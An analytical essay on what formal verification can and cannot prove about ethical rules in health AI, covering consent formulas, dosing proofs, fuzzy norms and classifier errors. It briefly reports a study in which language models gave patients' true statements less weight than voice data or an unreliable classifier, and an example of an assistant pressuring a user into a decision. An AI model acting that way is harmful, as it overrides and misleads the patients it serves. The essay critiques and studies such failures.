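# The Limits of Formal Verification for Ethical Judgements in Health AI

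## What a formal check of an ethical rule proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed the method over about sixty years, much of it for machinery whose failure can kill people. The driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro have run since 1998 on software whose logic the developers proved correct before they wrote the code. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an industry white paper with co-authors from a verification company, calls for makers of artificial organs to adopt the method. Other researchers have begun to apply it to ethical requirements: that a patient's consent is valid, that a system treats people fairly, and that it does no harm.

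Most patients would expect a hospital not to use their data after they have withdrawn consent. No program can check that rule until someone decides which events count as "use", what marks the moment of withdrawal, and whether "after" means forever.

### From sentence to formula

A checking program needs a specification, which states the requirement precisely, and usually a model, which is a simplified description of the states the system can be in and how it moves between them. The specification consists largely of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of something. For example, UseData(p, t) is true if the system uses data from patient p at time t, and Withdraw(p, t) is true if the system records that p withdrew at time t. A few symbols turn predicates into rules. Here φ stands for any statement and ¬φ for its denial.

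- O(φ): φ ought to be the case.
- P(φ): φ is permitted.
- F(φ): φ is forbidden, which is the same as O(¬φ).
- G(φ): φ is always the case, from now on.

The first three symbols belong to deontic logic, the logic of duties, and G belongs to temporal logic. Deontic temporal logic combines the two. Engineers had long relied on temporal logic alone, but Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argues that it is the wrong tool for obligations. In the case of the consent rule, if the system uses withdrawn data once, the statement "The system never uses withdrawn data" becomes false, but the system still has a duty not to use the data.

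Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, split the withdrawal rule into two formulas. Without the parts that deal with collecting data, they come to this:

O( Withdraw(p, t) → G ¬ConsentValid(p, t′) ), for every time t′ later than t

F( UseData(p, t) ∧ ¬ConsentValid(p, t) )

The arrow means "if ... then" and ∧ means "and". In English, once a patient withdraws, consent must count as invalid at every later time, and using data while consent is invalid is forbidden.

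### Three ways of checking

Model checking explores every path through the model. Suppose a hospital's software puts records in a queue each evening and analyses them overnight. A model checker would try the sequence in which a record enters the queue, the patient withdraws, and the analysis then runs. It would report a violation and print those steps. Testers can easily miss such a fault because it depends on the order of events, and each step works properly by itself. Malhotra and colleagues cite the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which formal analysis before launch found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed.

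An SMT solver such as Z3 works on formulas instead of paths and determines whether a set of them can all be true together. Suppose the set contains the two consent formulas, along with statements that a patient withdrew consent on Monday and that the system used her data on Tuesday. The first formula makes her consent invalid on Tuesday and the second excludes any use that day, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no situation fits all the statements. This proves only that the rules exclude the violation, because none of the formulas describes actual software. To check a system, one has to describe its behaviour in formulas, add the statement that the rule is broken somewhere, and test whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, the system as described obeys the rule.

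The remaining method checks the system while it is running. A monitor reads the log of events and reports a breach when it occurs. Runtime enforcement also intervenes. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) describes an "enforcer" that keeps a log of what a system does and can order it to carry out or refrain from certain actions. If the system has to request permission before each use of a record, the enforcer can refuse. Both monitoring and enforcement depend on events being reported to the log. If a doctor copies a file to a laptop, that use of the data may never be logged.

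### What the proof leaves open

A successful proof shows that the modelled system satisfies the written formula under the stated assumptions. It does not show that the model matches the hospital or that the formula matches the ethical principle. Proponents of formal methods acknowledge this limit, as critics do. Drechsler and Plump (2026), who want to build checkable ethical properties into AI training, give the example in *Formal Raising* of an assistant that presses a user towards a decision. If the model of the world classifies the pressure as non-manipulative, the reasoning program will approve it without making any logical error.

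The formula itself can contain ordinary mistakes. Hublet and colleagues illustrate their method with a rule that whenever an application uses someone's data for a purpose, that person must have consented to it at some earlier time. This is correct for the policy they wrote it for, which only requires consent before use, but it fails as a version of the withdrawal rule. A patient who consented in January and withdrew in March still consented at some earlier time, so the formula allows the use of her data in April. The pair of formulas from Adedeji and colleagues is instead too strict. Read literally, it makes consent invalid at every time after a withdrawal, even if the patient changes her mind and signs a new form in June.

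A formal consent rule must also specify how far back a withdrawal reaches, which the English sentence could leave open. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) allows both granting and revoking to be retroactive or not, in any combination. A hospital that stops collecting data in March but goes on analysing what it gathered in February may comply on one reading and break the rule on another. A proof will work equally well for either reading, even if the one chosen is bad.

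Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people actually want. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) extends validation to ethical behaviour by checking whether the system matches the standards that regulators set and whether its users find it acceptable. *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017) counts a model as formally correct only when it has passed both verification and validation. Validation mostly involves consulting people. For an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care, the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews, simulations and feedback on prototypes. These might lead to requirements such as a manual override and training for staff who rely on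 the machine too much.

Expert review does not guarantee that the formulas are correct either. Hublet and colleagues re-examined an existing translation of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into more than 900 logical formulas. Legal experts had validated a small part of the translation, including the formula for Article 7(1), which requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. But the formula imposed this duty only if the person consented at the exact moment of processing, which rarely happens. Hublet and colleagues suspect that the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the predicates meant and because the notation for time was too hard to read. Their own correction also calls for some caution, because no lawyer took part in it and they had to reconstruct the meaning of parts of the older notation.

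### A requirement that suits proof

Some medical requirements, such as a limit on drug concentration, can be translated into formal terms far more faithfully. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a small neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. They required that the concentration never exceed a fixed limit, C_safe.

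They model the body as a single well-mixed container, in which the concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then decays. Of the network they ask only that, for every current concentration c between zero and the limit,

c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe

where f(c) is the dose the network picks and peak(f(c)) is the most that this dose will ever add. That inequality is simple enough for an automatic solver to check over the whole range of permitted inputs. Getting from one dose to an unlimited series takes a proof by induction, which Sirman and colleagues wrote in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. Doses are far enough apart for earlier ones to have peaked before the next arrives. What remains of them can only fall, so the remainder plus the new peak stays under the limit, and the same argument applies to the dose after that.

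The requirement suits proof because its terms are measurable and its threshold is agreed in advance. A laboratory can measure the concentration, and two competent pharmacists given the same reading and limit will agree on which is larger. Whether the limit is right is a medical question, but people can settle it beforehand rather than for each patient.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. It covers adults between 50 and 100 kg, so a patient who weighs 45 kg falls outside it. It assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally infuse vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. The total in the printed theorem counts only the doses that the network has given; any drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is not counted. The theorem also sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it while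 the infection went untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, which was not their aim. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), which contains a version of the same proof, concludes that an overdose "could never occur", where "overdose" means crossing C_safe in the model.

A rule that sets a numerical limit can also be incomplete. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) examines a specification for a pain-relief pump, written as a public example at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration. Patients can press a button for an extra dose, and the pump must refuse if that dose would take the total over a set period past a hard limit. Automated reasoning found that an overdose was still possible,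 because the pump also delivers a slow background flow, for which the specification set no such limit. If a patient requests extra doses soon after the pump starts, the set period still includes time before it was running, so the total is low and the pump gives the doses. As that earlier time drops out of the period, the background flow takes the total past the maximum. The specification's writers confirmed that they had left out a requirement by accident. Once Vašíček and colleagues added it, the same search found no overdose, though they warn that this does not prove that none is possible.

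Even with a correct proof that the pump obeyed the original button rule, the patient could still have received too much. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a similar case in a related pump design, where an automatic check found a subtly incorrect requirement in one of six components. Finding such gaps before anyone builds the device may be as useful as the proofs.

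### Machine ethics and its early doubts

Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that uphold ethical values, took shape as a research area in the 2000s, and researchers began applying formal verification to it about a decade later. In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published a method for proving that an autonomous system always picks the most ethical plan available to it. Their program received a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chose the plan with the least serious violations under that ranking. One application was an unmanned aircraft. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reproduces the form of the rules, in which doing action *a* counts as a violation of principle φ. The program relied on outside sources to label which actions violated which principles, and the proof took those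 labels as given.

Dennis and Fisher, writing with Charisi and others in 2017, thought that verification would struggle with components that learn, and that proving things about a complete, complex system was probably unrealistic. They also thought that a general ethical term can be programmed only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear meaning, because nobody can anticipate every interpretation that circumstances might require.

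The first of these doubts has weakened, because the vancomycin proof concerns a learned component, though a very small one with a purely numerical requirement. The second largely stands, as Drechsler and Plump still regard verifying the internals of arbitrary large language models as unrealistic with current techniques. Faster solvers do not address the doubt about ethical terms, which contains two problems that are easy to confuse.

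A term is context-sensitive if the same act falls under it in some circumstances and not in others. Opening a patient's record is proper when the doctor on duty needs it for treatment, but not when a colleague is curious. "Purpose" is context-sensitive in data protection law, and *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) points out that a program can check limits on data use only if somebody first defines purpose precisely and finds a way to compare the stated purpose with what the software does. That is hard, but more information and more conditions can reduce the difficulty.

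Here, a term is subjective if competent people who know all the same facts can still disagree about whether it applies. If a patient agreed to monitoring because her family insisted, two experienced psychiatrists who hear the same account may disagree about whether she agreed freely. If the rule added a condition such as "no undue pressure", they could still disagree about which pressure is "undue". Priorities can differ too, and Drechsler and Plump point out that two institutions running the same reasoning program can reach opposite decisions about the same case if they rank privacy differently. Each decision would be provably correct under that institution's own specification.

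## Ethical rules written as formulas for mental-health monitoring

Digital phenotyping tracks a person's behaviour from moment to moment through data from personal devices, usually phones and wearables. Adedeji and colleagues, whose withdrawal rule appears in the previous section, are running a study that extends the method to financial data. People with bipolar disorder tend to spend more during manic episodes, so bank records can contain signs of illness. Collecting these records takes little effort from participants, which may mean fewer gaps in the data, but the records are very sensitive and their misuse can have legal and economic consequences.

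To decide which rules such a system needs, the researchers drew on earlier literature, the EU's AI Act, their institution's ethics review and a formal assessment of data protection risks. They wrote the rules in deontic temporal logic and tested them with Z3.

### The six formulas

In the formulas, S stands for a monitoring system, p for a participant and t for a time. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∀ means "for every". The first three formulas deal with consent.

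(1) O( ConsentValid(p, t) → Cap(p) ∧ Info(p) ∧ Vol(p) )

A participant's consent is valid only if she has decision-making capacity, has adequate information and agrees voluntarily. Meeting all three conditions does not by itself make consent valid.

(2) O( Withdraw(S, p, t) → G ¬ConsentValid(p, t′) ), for every t′ later than t

Once the system records that she has withdrawn, her consent is invalid at every later time.

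(3) F( (Collect(S, f, p, t) ∨ UseData(S, p, t)) ∧ ¬ConsentValid(p, t) )

While her consent is invalid, the system must not collect any field f of her financial data or use data it already has. A field is one item in a record, such as an amount or a merchant's name.

(4) F( Collect(S, f, p, t) ∧ IdentifyingField(f) ∧ ¬Necessary(f, ρ) )

The system must not collect a field that could identify her unless the field is necessary for the research purpose, ρ.

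(5) O( Responsible(S) → Fair(S) ∧ BiasMitigated(S) ∧ ∀p,t ¬Discriminate(S, p, t) )

If a system is responsible, it must meet a defined standard of fairness, its developers must have reduced its biases, and it must never produce a discriminatory outcome for anyone. The formula does not specify which standard of fairness applies.

(6) Ethical(A) → ∀S ( Supervises(A, S) → Constraints(S) )

Here A is an oversight agent, software that supervises monitoring systems, and Constraints(S) stands for formulas (1) to (5) applied to S. An agent counts as ethical only if every system it supervises obeys all five formulas. The agent is so far only a concept.

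### An empty example

Adedeji and colleagues first used Z3 to check whether all six formulas could be true together. Z3 returned "satisfiable" and an example in which the system collects no data, uses none and records no withdrawals, and no agent supervises it.

The researchers expected this, because the check detects only contradictions. The form of the rules guarantees an empty example, because every formula either forbids something or states what must hold if something else does, and none requires a system to do anything. If Collect, UseData, Withdraw, ConsentValid, Responsible and Ethical are false everywhere, all six formulas are true. Anyone can confirm this by hand, so the result is weak evidence that a working study could follow the rules.

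Engineers call it vacuous satisfaction when a system obeys a rule only because the situation the rule governs never arises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule. To detect the problem, a program replaces part of the rule with other statements and checks the system again. If the rule still holds whatever statement replaces "an acknowledgement follows", the original pass did not depend on acknowledgements.

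Gurfinkel and Chechik quote a 1997 finding by IBM researchers that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as a standard step.

An empty example from Z3 is less worrying than a vacuous pass in hardware. The IBM engineers were checking particular designs, whereas Z3 could return any situation that fitted the formulas and happened to return an empty one. Adedeji and colleagues therefore used Z3 to test separately whether a system could collect data and meet all the ethical requirements. It could, so the rules do not forbid data collection altogether.

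Vacuity would matter more in a real monitoring app. If the app had no way to leave the study, it would never record a withdrawal and so would satisfy formula (2). The same would happen if a participant withdrew by phone and the receptionist forgot to enter it. The researchers' English version of the rule requires that participants keep the right to withdraw "at any time without penalty", but the formulas cover only what follows from a recorded withdrawal. Branching temporal logic, which Gurfinkel and Chechik study, could express the added requirement that, from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a recorded withdrawal. To add "without penalty", somebody would have to decide whether, for instance, losing free access to the app counts as a penalty.

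### What "unsatisfiable" shows

The main tests concerned violations. Adedeji and colleagues described a scenario that breaks each rule and added it to the formulas:

- consent counts as valid although a condition for it is missing;
- consent continues after withdrawal;
- a system collects or uses data without valid consent;
- a system collects identifying data it does not need;
- a system breaks the requirements for responsible AI;
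- an ethical agent supervises a system that breaks the rules.

Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" every time because each scenario contradicts a rule the researchers had already asserted. In the first scenario, for example, a participant's consent might be valid even though she lacks capacity, which formula (1) rules out.

These tests can find mistakes in the formulas. If someone had written the arrow in formula (1) backwards, so that capacity, information and voluntariness made consent valid, Z3 would have reported that the first scenario was possible. But, like the Z3 example in the previous section, the tests provide no evidence about how a real system behaves, or how the oversight agent would behave if someone built it. The researchers suggest that a large language model could serve as this agent, with the rules integrated into its reasoning, but a language model can misapply a rule even if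 the rules are consistent.

The results also show that the solver treats duties as facts. In deontic logic, a duty still holds after someone breaches it, so the violating scenarios would have been satisfiable if Z3 had handled duties that way. But before running the tests, the researchers converted the deontic formulas into ordinary constraints. "Consent ought to be invalid after withdrawal" became "consent is invalid after withdrawal", which made it logically impossible to break the rule.

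This makes the converted rules unsuitable for deciding what to do after a breach. Suppose a system has used a participant's data without valid consent, and its operators must decide whether to delete the results, tell her, or both. Adding the breach to the rules creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including both "delete the results" and "keep the results".

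Laws contain many duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) gives the example of a provider that must correct, withdraw, disable or recall its high-risk AI system if it has reason to think the system does not conform to the Act. Standard deontic logic runs into inconsistencies with such duties, so Lawniczak used a variant designed for these duties and encoded selected examples from the Act.

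### A participant who wants to return

The published formulas have some consequences that the reported tests do not cover. For example, because of the flaw in formula (2) described in the previous section, a participant who withdraws in March cannot validly rejoin in June. The framework has no predicate for giving consent again, so it can describe her case only as a withdrawal in March followed by valid consent in June. The same description fits a system that wrongly treats her consent as continuing. Z3 therefore rejects both cases, and the result that confirms the withdrawal rule also excludes her valid return.

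One repair is to add a predicate, NewConsent(S, p, t), which is true if the participant gives new consent to the system at time t. The rule then becomes:

O( Withdraw(S, p, t) ∧ no NewConsent(S, p, u) with t < u ≤ t′ → ¬ConsentValid(p, t′) ), for every t′ later than t

Under this rule, her consent is invalid in April and May but can become valid again in June if the conditions in formula (1) hold. The rule applies again if she withdraws in September. The standard temporal operator for "until" would not work here, because it requires the awaited event to happen eventually. A rule that consent stays invalid "until" a person gives new consent would therefore fail for anyone who withdrew permanently.

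The repair requires someone to decide what counts as new consent. The patient might tap "continue" on a reminder, or sign a form during a manic episode. She might also agree to future monitoring without meaning to release the data the system gathered before she left.

Formula (1) makes the second of these cases harder, because Cap(p), Info(p) and Vol(p) do not refer to a time. If the participant had capacity in January, the formula treats her as still having it in June. This is a serious gap in a system for monitoring an episodic illness. Replacing Cap(p) with Cap(p, t) would let capacity change, but formula (1) would then make her consent invalid whenever she lost capacity, even if she had agreed while well that monitoring should continue during an episode. Whether her earlier consent should still count is an ethical question that the notation cannot settle.

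ConsentValid(p, t) also does not specify which system the consent is for. If the formulas covered two studies and a participant withdrew from one, their consent to the other would become invalid too. Adding S to the predicate fixes this without raising any difficult ethical question.

### An unfair system that breaks no rule

Formula (5) requires too little. A system might wrongly flag people with irregular incomes as unwell far more often than people with salaries. If nobody labels the system responsible, the condition in the formula is false and the system breaks no rule. An oversight agent could supervise it and still count as ethical, because formula (6) requires only that the system obey formulas (1) to (5). The scenario the researchers tested must have included the label, because without it Z3 would have found no contradiction.

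Adedeji and colleagues describe fairness, bias mitigation and the absence of discrimination as necessary conditions for responsibility. Formula (5) works well as a partial definition of that word, but it gives no system a duty to be responsible. A repair is to make the duty depend on what the system does:

O( UseData(S, p, t) → Fair(S) ∧ BiasMitigated(S) ∧ ¬Discriminate(S, p, t) )

Under the repaired rule, any system that uses a participant's data must meet the requirements, whatever its label. But developers often have to run a prototype on real data to discover its biases, and the rule forbids this until they have dealt with those biases. An exemption for prototypes would have to define when a prototype becomes a working system, which could be when a doctor first sees the output or only when a doctor first acts on it. The choice of a fairness standard also matters more after the repair,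 because developers can no longer avoid the standard by leaving off the label.

Formula (4) has a smaller gap because it limits the collection of identifying data but not its use. The researchers separated collection from use so that formula (3) would cover data that a system uses but did not collect. If another organisation supplied merchants' names, the system could use them even when it did not need them, as long as the participant's consent was valid.

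### Whether the formulas express the AI Act

Adedeji and colleagues state that formulas (1) to (3) correspond to the data governance obligations in Article 10 of the AI Act and that formula (5) implements the article's requirements on bias. They conclude that software can check high-level obligations in the Act.

Article 10 does not support the claim about consent. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, concerns the data that developers use to build and test high-risk AI systems. Developers must manage matters such as where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures, and what is missing from it. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The article does not mention consent, capacity or withdrawal. Its closest requirement is that developers' practices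 cover the original purpose of collecting personal data. The formulas also contain no predicates for the article's requirements on representativeness and errors.

Rules on consent to the use of personal data come mainly from the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that EU data protection law continues to apply alongside the AI Act. The AI Act also has its own consent rule for tests of AI systems in real-world conditions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, participants must give free and informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without detriment and without giving a reason. Formulas (1) and (2) are much closer to Article 61 than to Article 10, although they leave out the protection from detriment.

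The claim about bias is more plausible. Article 10 requires developers to look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. Formula (5) is stricter because a single discriminatory outcome at any time violates it, but it is also weaker because Article 10 applies to high-risk systems whether or not anyone calls them responsible.

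The formulas can also conflict with each other where the Act allows an exception. Developers may need sensitive data, such as health records, to check whether a system is biased. The Act's new Article 4a, which appears in Osborne Clarke's copy, lets them use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The listed conditions do not include consent, though data protection law still applies. Formula (3) forbids any use of data without valid consent, even to find and correct bias.

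Article 10 may not apply to the researchers' own study. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. For systems that the Act does cover, the main duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a digital rights network, gives new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for many of the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

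A faithful translation of the Act would need more kinds of logic than the formulas use. Lawniczak found that the Act's provisions also depend on who has a duty, what that party believes, and when events happen. Many provisions have exceptions, and some use terms of degree such as "strictly necessary". The experiments so far cover obligations, prohibitions, permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations and the duties of particular parties. However, the software could not find any example situation to confirm that one logic designed to represent the duties of particular parties was consistent.

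Formalisation worked better for the simpler provisions. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and automated tools proved a correct conclusion from it and found a counterexample to an incorrect one. However, the encoding, a sample from an early experiment, is narrower than the law. One provision bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The formula applies only if a system uses a subliminal technique, has or may have harmful consequences, and has the purpose of distorting behaviour. It would therefore not ban a system that distorts behaviour unintentionally, although the law could.

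### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Adedeji and colleagues present their framework as an early step and list many of its limits. They have not tested it with real data or a real system. It covers only data collection and modelling, so it has no rules for how long organisations may keep data or how they should monitor a system in use. It does not fully account for differences in ethical norms between regions, cultures and institutions, and people may try to manipulate or bypass its rules.

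The framework recognises consent as the only basis for using data, leaving out proxy decisions, public interest and clinical necessity. So if a participant lacks capacity, formulas (1) and (3) together forbid any use of her data, even if a legal representative has agreed on her behalf and the monitoring would help her.

The framework also does not assess whether the research purpose is justified. If a study aimed to learn which shops attract people during manic episodes so that retailers could target them, merchants' names would be necessary for that purpose, and formula (4) would allow the system to collect them. Even when the purpose is good, the results can be misused. The researchers point out that insurers or lenders could use mental health assessments to discriminate against people even if the model that produced them met every formal fairness requirement.

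The main limit of the consent formulas is that they assume capacity, adequate information and voluntariness can be formally defined and verified. Adedeji and colleagues accept that these depend on context and often need human interpretation, especially in mental health. Assessing capacity may require clinical judgement, and whether someone agreed voluntarily may depend on their social circumstances. They suggest that people or AI systems could make these assessments using tools such as questionnaires, and that a person should review uncertain cases. But in the formulas, Cap(p) and Vol(p) can only be true or false, with no value for "uncertain" that would send a case to a reviewer.

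## Who decides whether a condition is met

A checking program receives "the patient has capacity" or "the patient is distressed" as true or false. That value has to come from outside the formulas. It could come from a sensor with a threshold, a classifier (a program that has learned from examples to sort cases), a language model, the patient's own report, or a clinician. A program can reason correctly from a wrong value, as in Drechsler and Plump's example of the pressuring assistant.

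### The curtain rule

SLEEC rules set out social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements for autonomous systems. In a standard example, a user tells a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless she is undressed, but if she is also "highly distressed", it should open them anyway. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) rewrites this rule as an if-then-else chain and proposes a way to compute both conditions.

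The robot uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The user scores each type of clothing by how much it contributes to her being dressed. In the example, a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4, and jewellery 0. The robot takes the highest score for each type of garment, so a second pair of socks adds nothing, and then adds these scores together. She counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, so a shirt and trousers, at 0.9, are enough. A user wearing one sock, scored at 0.12, and a hat, scored at 0.11, reaches only 0.23, so the robot treats her as undressed.

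If followed literally, however, the printed algorithm classes the user in the shirt and trousers as undressed. It makes one pass for each garment, but the first pass adds the score for the trousers and the second only removes that score from the list, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the shirt.

Distress takes more steps. The robot measures blood pressure, temperature and heart rate, and calculates how far each reading is low, medium or high. It treats age in the same way, so that a 40-year-old is middle-aged to degree 0.29 and young to degree 0.1. A set of rules then links combinations of these to a level of distress. One rule, for instance, states that if the user is old and all three readings are high, distress is high. The robot combines the rules into a weighted average:

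D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the distress level that rule *i* gives, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The weight wᵢ is the degree to which the rule's weakest condition holds. In the worked example, D* is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains.

### What graded truth solves and what it leaves

Graded truth handles borderline cases better than a plain yes or no. It also lets people apply their own standards of dress, since one user can score a nightgown at 0.8 and another at 0.3. But the robot either opens the curtains or leaves them closed, so there is still a sharp cutoff, with the curtains staying closed at 0.599 and opening at 0.601.

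The scores also account only for vague words, not for poor evidence. A total of 0.23 is the degree to which "dressed" applies to the user, not the probability that she is dressed, and she can score 0.23 even when the robot has identified her clothes exactly. If its camera misses a dress under a blanket, the robot will still compute a precise score, but it will be based on the wrong clothes.

Somebody must also choose a level of distress for each combination of age group and readings. With three age groups and three levels for each of the three readings, there are 81 combinations. The user sets her own clothing scores, but nobody asks her about the distress levels. For the cut-off, Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 as the point above which "high" outweighs "medium". By their formula, if only medium and high rules apply, that point is 0.65, and a result of 0.635 means that medium distress has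 55% of the weight. With a cut-off of 0.65, the same user's curtains would stay closed.

The heart-rate bands show how easily such choices go wrong. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 counts as medium, and only a rate above 180 counts as fully high. These numbers match the usual guidance for exercise, in which 180 is the estimated maximum at that age, and 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of it. A 40-year-old woman sitting in bed with a pulse of 130 would get a "medium" reading, although a resting pulse that high would worry a nurse.

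Better bands would fix that fault, but a raised pulse still might not mean distress. A fever or a flight of stairs can raise it too. Beta blockers can keep it low in someone who is terrified, and a person in despair may have normal readings. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that mental health clinicians use biological measures mainly to rule out other explanations or to guide treatment. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate their method with a calculation, not a trial, so there is no evidence yet on how often D* matches how people feel.

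*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold et al., 2026) extends the graded approach to norms such as privacy, fairness and social acceptability. Each norm has a weight for its importance and a function that returns a negative number when an action violates the norm, further below zero for worse violations. A supervising program then adjusts the system's planned action to reduce violations while keeping the change small. The framework takes the functions and weights as given, so somebody would still have to write a function that returns, say, −0.3 for a slightly unfair action.

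### A classifier's errors under a valid proof

A classifier could supply Cap(p), the predicate for decision-making capacity in the consent formulas. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants lack capacity, and the classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Lack capacity (100) | Have capacity (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags them | 90 | 45 |
| Classifier passes them | 10 | 855 |

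The system accepts consent from ten people who cannot validly give it and wrongly excludes 45 who can, a third of the 135 people it flags. Yet a proof that the system never uses data from anyone whose Cap(p) is false still holds for all 1,000 participants. The system's log would also show no breach, because it records those ten people as having capacity.

Developers can trade one error for the other. A more cautious setting might miss only two of the 100 people who lack capacity, but its specificity would fall to 80%, so it would exclude 180 people who have capacity. Whether eight fewer invalid consents justify 135 more exclusions is an ethical question, and the formula gives the same result for both settings.

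Because capacity can change, the classifier might run every week, and its errors would add up. If the errors were independent from week to week, about 93% of people who kept their capacity all year would be wrongly excluded at least once. Real errors tend to recur in the same people, so fewer people would be wrongly excluded, but the exclusions would fall repeatedly on those whose speech or habits the classifier misreads.

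### Why verifying the classifier does not close the gap

It may seem that the solution is to verify the classifier as well. Neural-network verification proves that a network behaves in a stated way for every input in a given range, as the vancomycin proof did for drug concentrations. For a network that classifies images, a typical property is that its answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε:

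for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, class(x′) = class(x)

This is worth proving, because it means that slightly dimmer light cannot switch the answer from "distressed" to "calm". But suppose the network mistakes a frown of concentration for distress. The proof then guarantees the same mistake for every similar image. The property that patients need is a different one:

for every image x, class(x) = "distressed" exactly when the person in x is distressed

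No verifier can check this, because its last part is about a person and the verifier has only pixel values. "Distressed" has no definition in terms of pixels, and if someone could write one, developers would hardly need a network that learns from examples. The vancomycin proof avoided this problem because its rule was about the network's own inputs and outputs.

Drechsler and Plump recommend proving properties of the parts around a learned component, such as its interfaces and the tools it can call, and connecting those guarantees to the statistical component. Such a proof could show that an app never collects data until the classifier has passed the participant. Testing would still be needed to measure how often the classifier is right.

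### The patient's word against the machine's

The robot could also ask the user whether she is distressed, but people hide distress, some are too ill to answer, and someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever. Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians rarely treat questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a self-report measure of depression, as definitive on their own. Still, the user knows things that no sensor can measure, and a system should have a good reason for overruling her.

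Language models that combine several sources may give a patient's own account less weight than other data. In *The doctor will polygraph you now*, Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a patient's statement about smoking together with measurements of the patient's voice. The measurements came from recordings of 17 patients who had disordered voices but had never smoked. Half the models gave the voice data more weight than the patient's statement in most cases. The researchers then added a hypothetical prediction from a voice classifier whose "smoker" labels are right only about 65–72% of the time. With the prediction added, nine of the ten models favoured the data or the prediction in over 90% of cases. GPT-4 had accepted the patient's statement in every case before the prediction was added, and accepted it in none afterwards.

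The samples were synthetic, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the patients' denials were true in every case, and telling the models about the illnesses that had altered the voices reduced the bias in only some models. A predicate such as Smoker(p) would hide the conflict, because the formula receives only the final value.

Whether a patient smokes is a factual question that a blood test could help to settle. Nothing outside the patient can similarly help to settle whether they are distressed, so designers often turn to clinicians.

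### How far clinicians agree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Graders check a model's answers against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the grading, physicians also judged whether particular answers met particular criteria, with two physicians judging most cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

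The physicians agreed in over three-quarters of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked "met" at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases. By this rough calculation, the physicians' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. They disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about whether an answer should have asked for more context.

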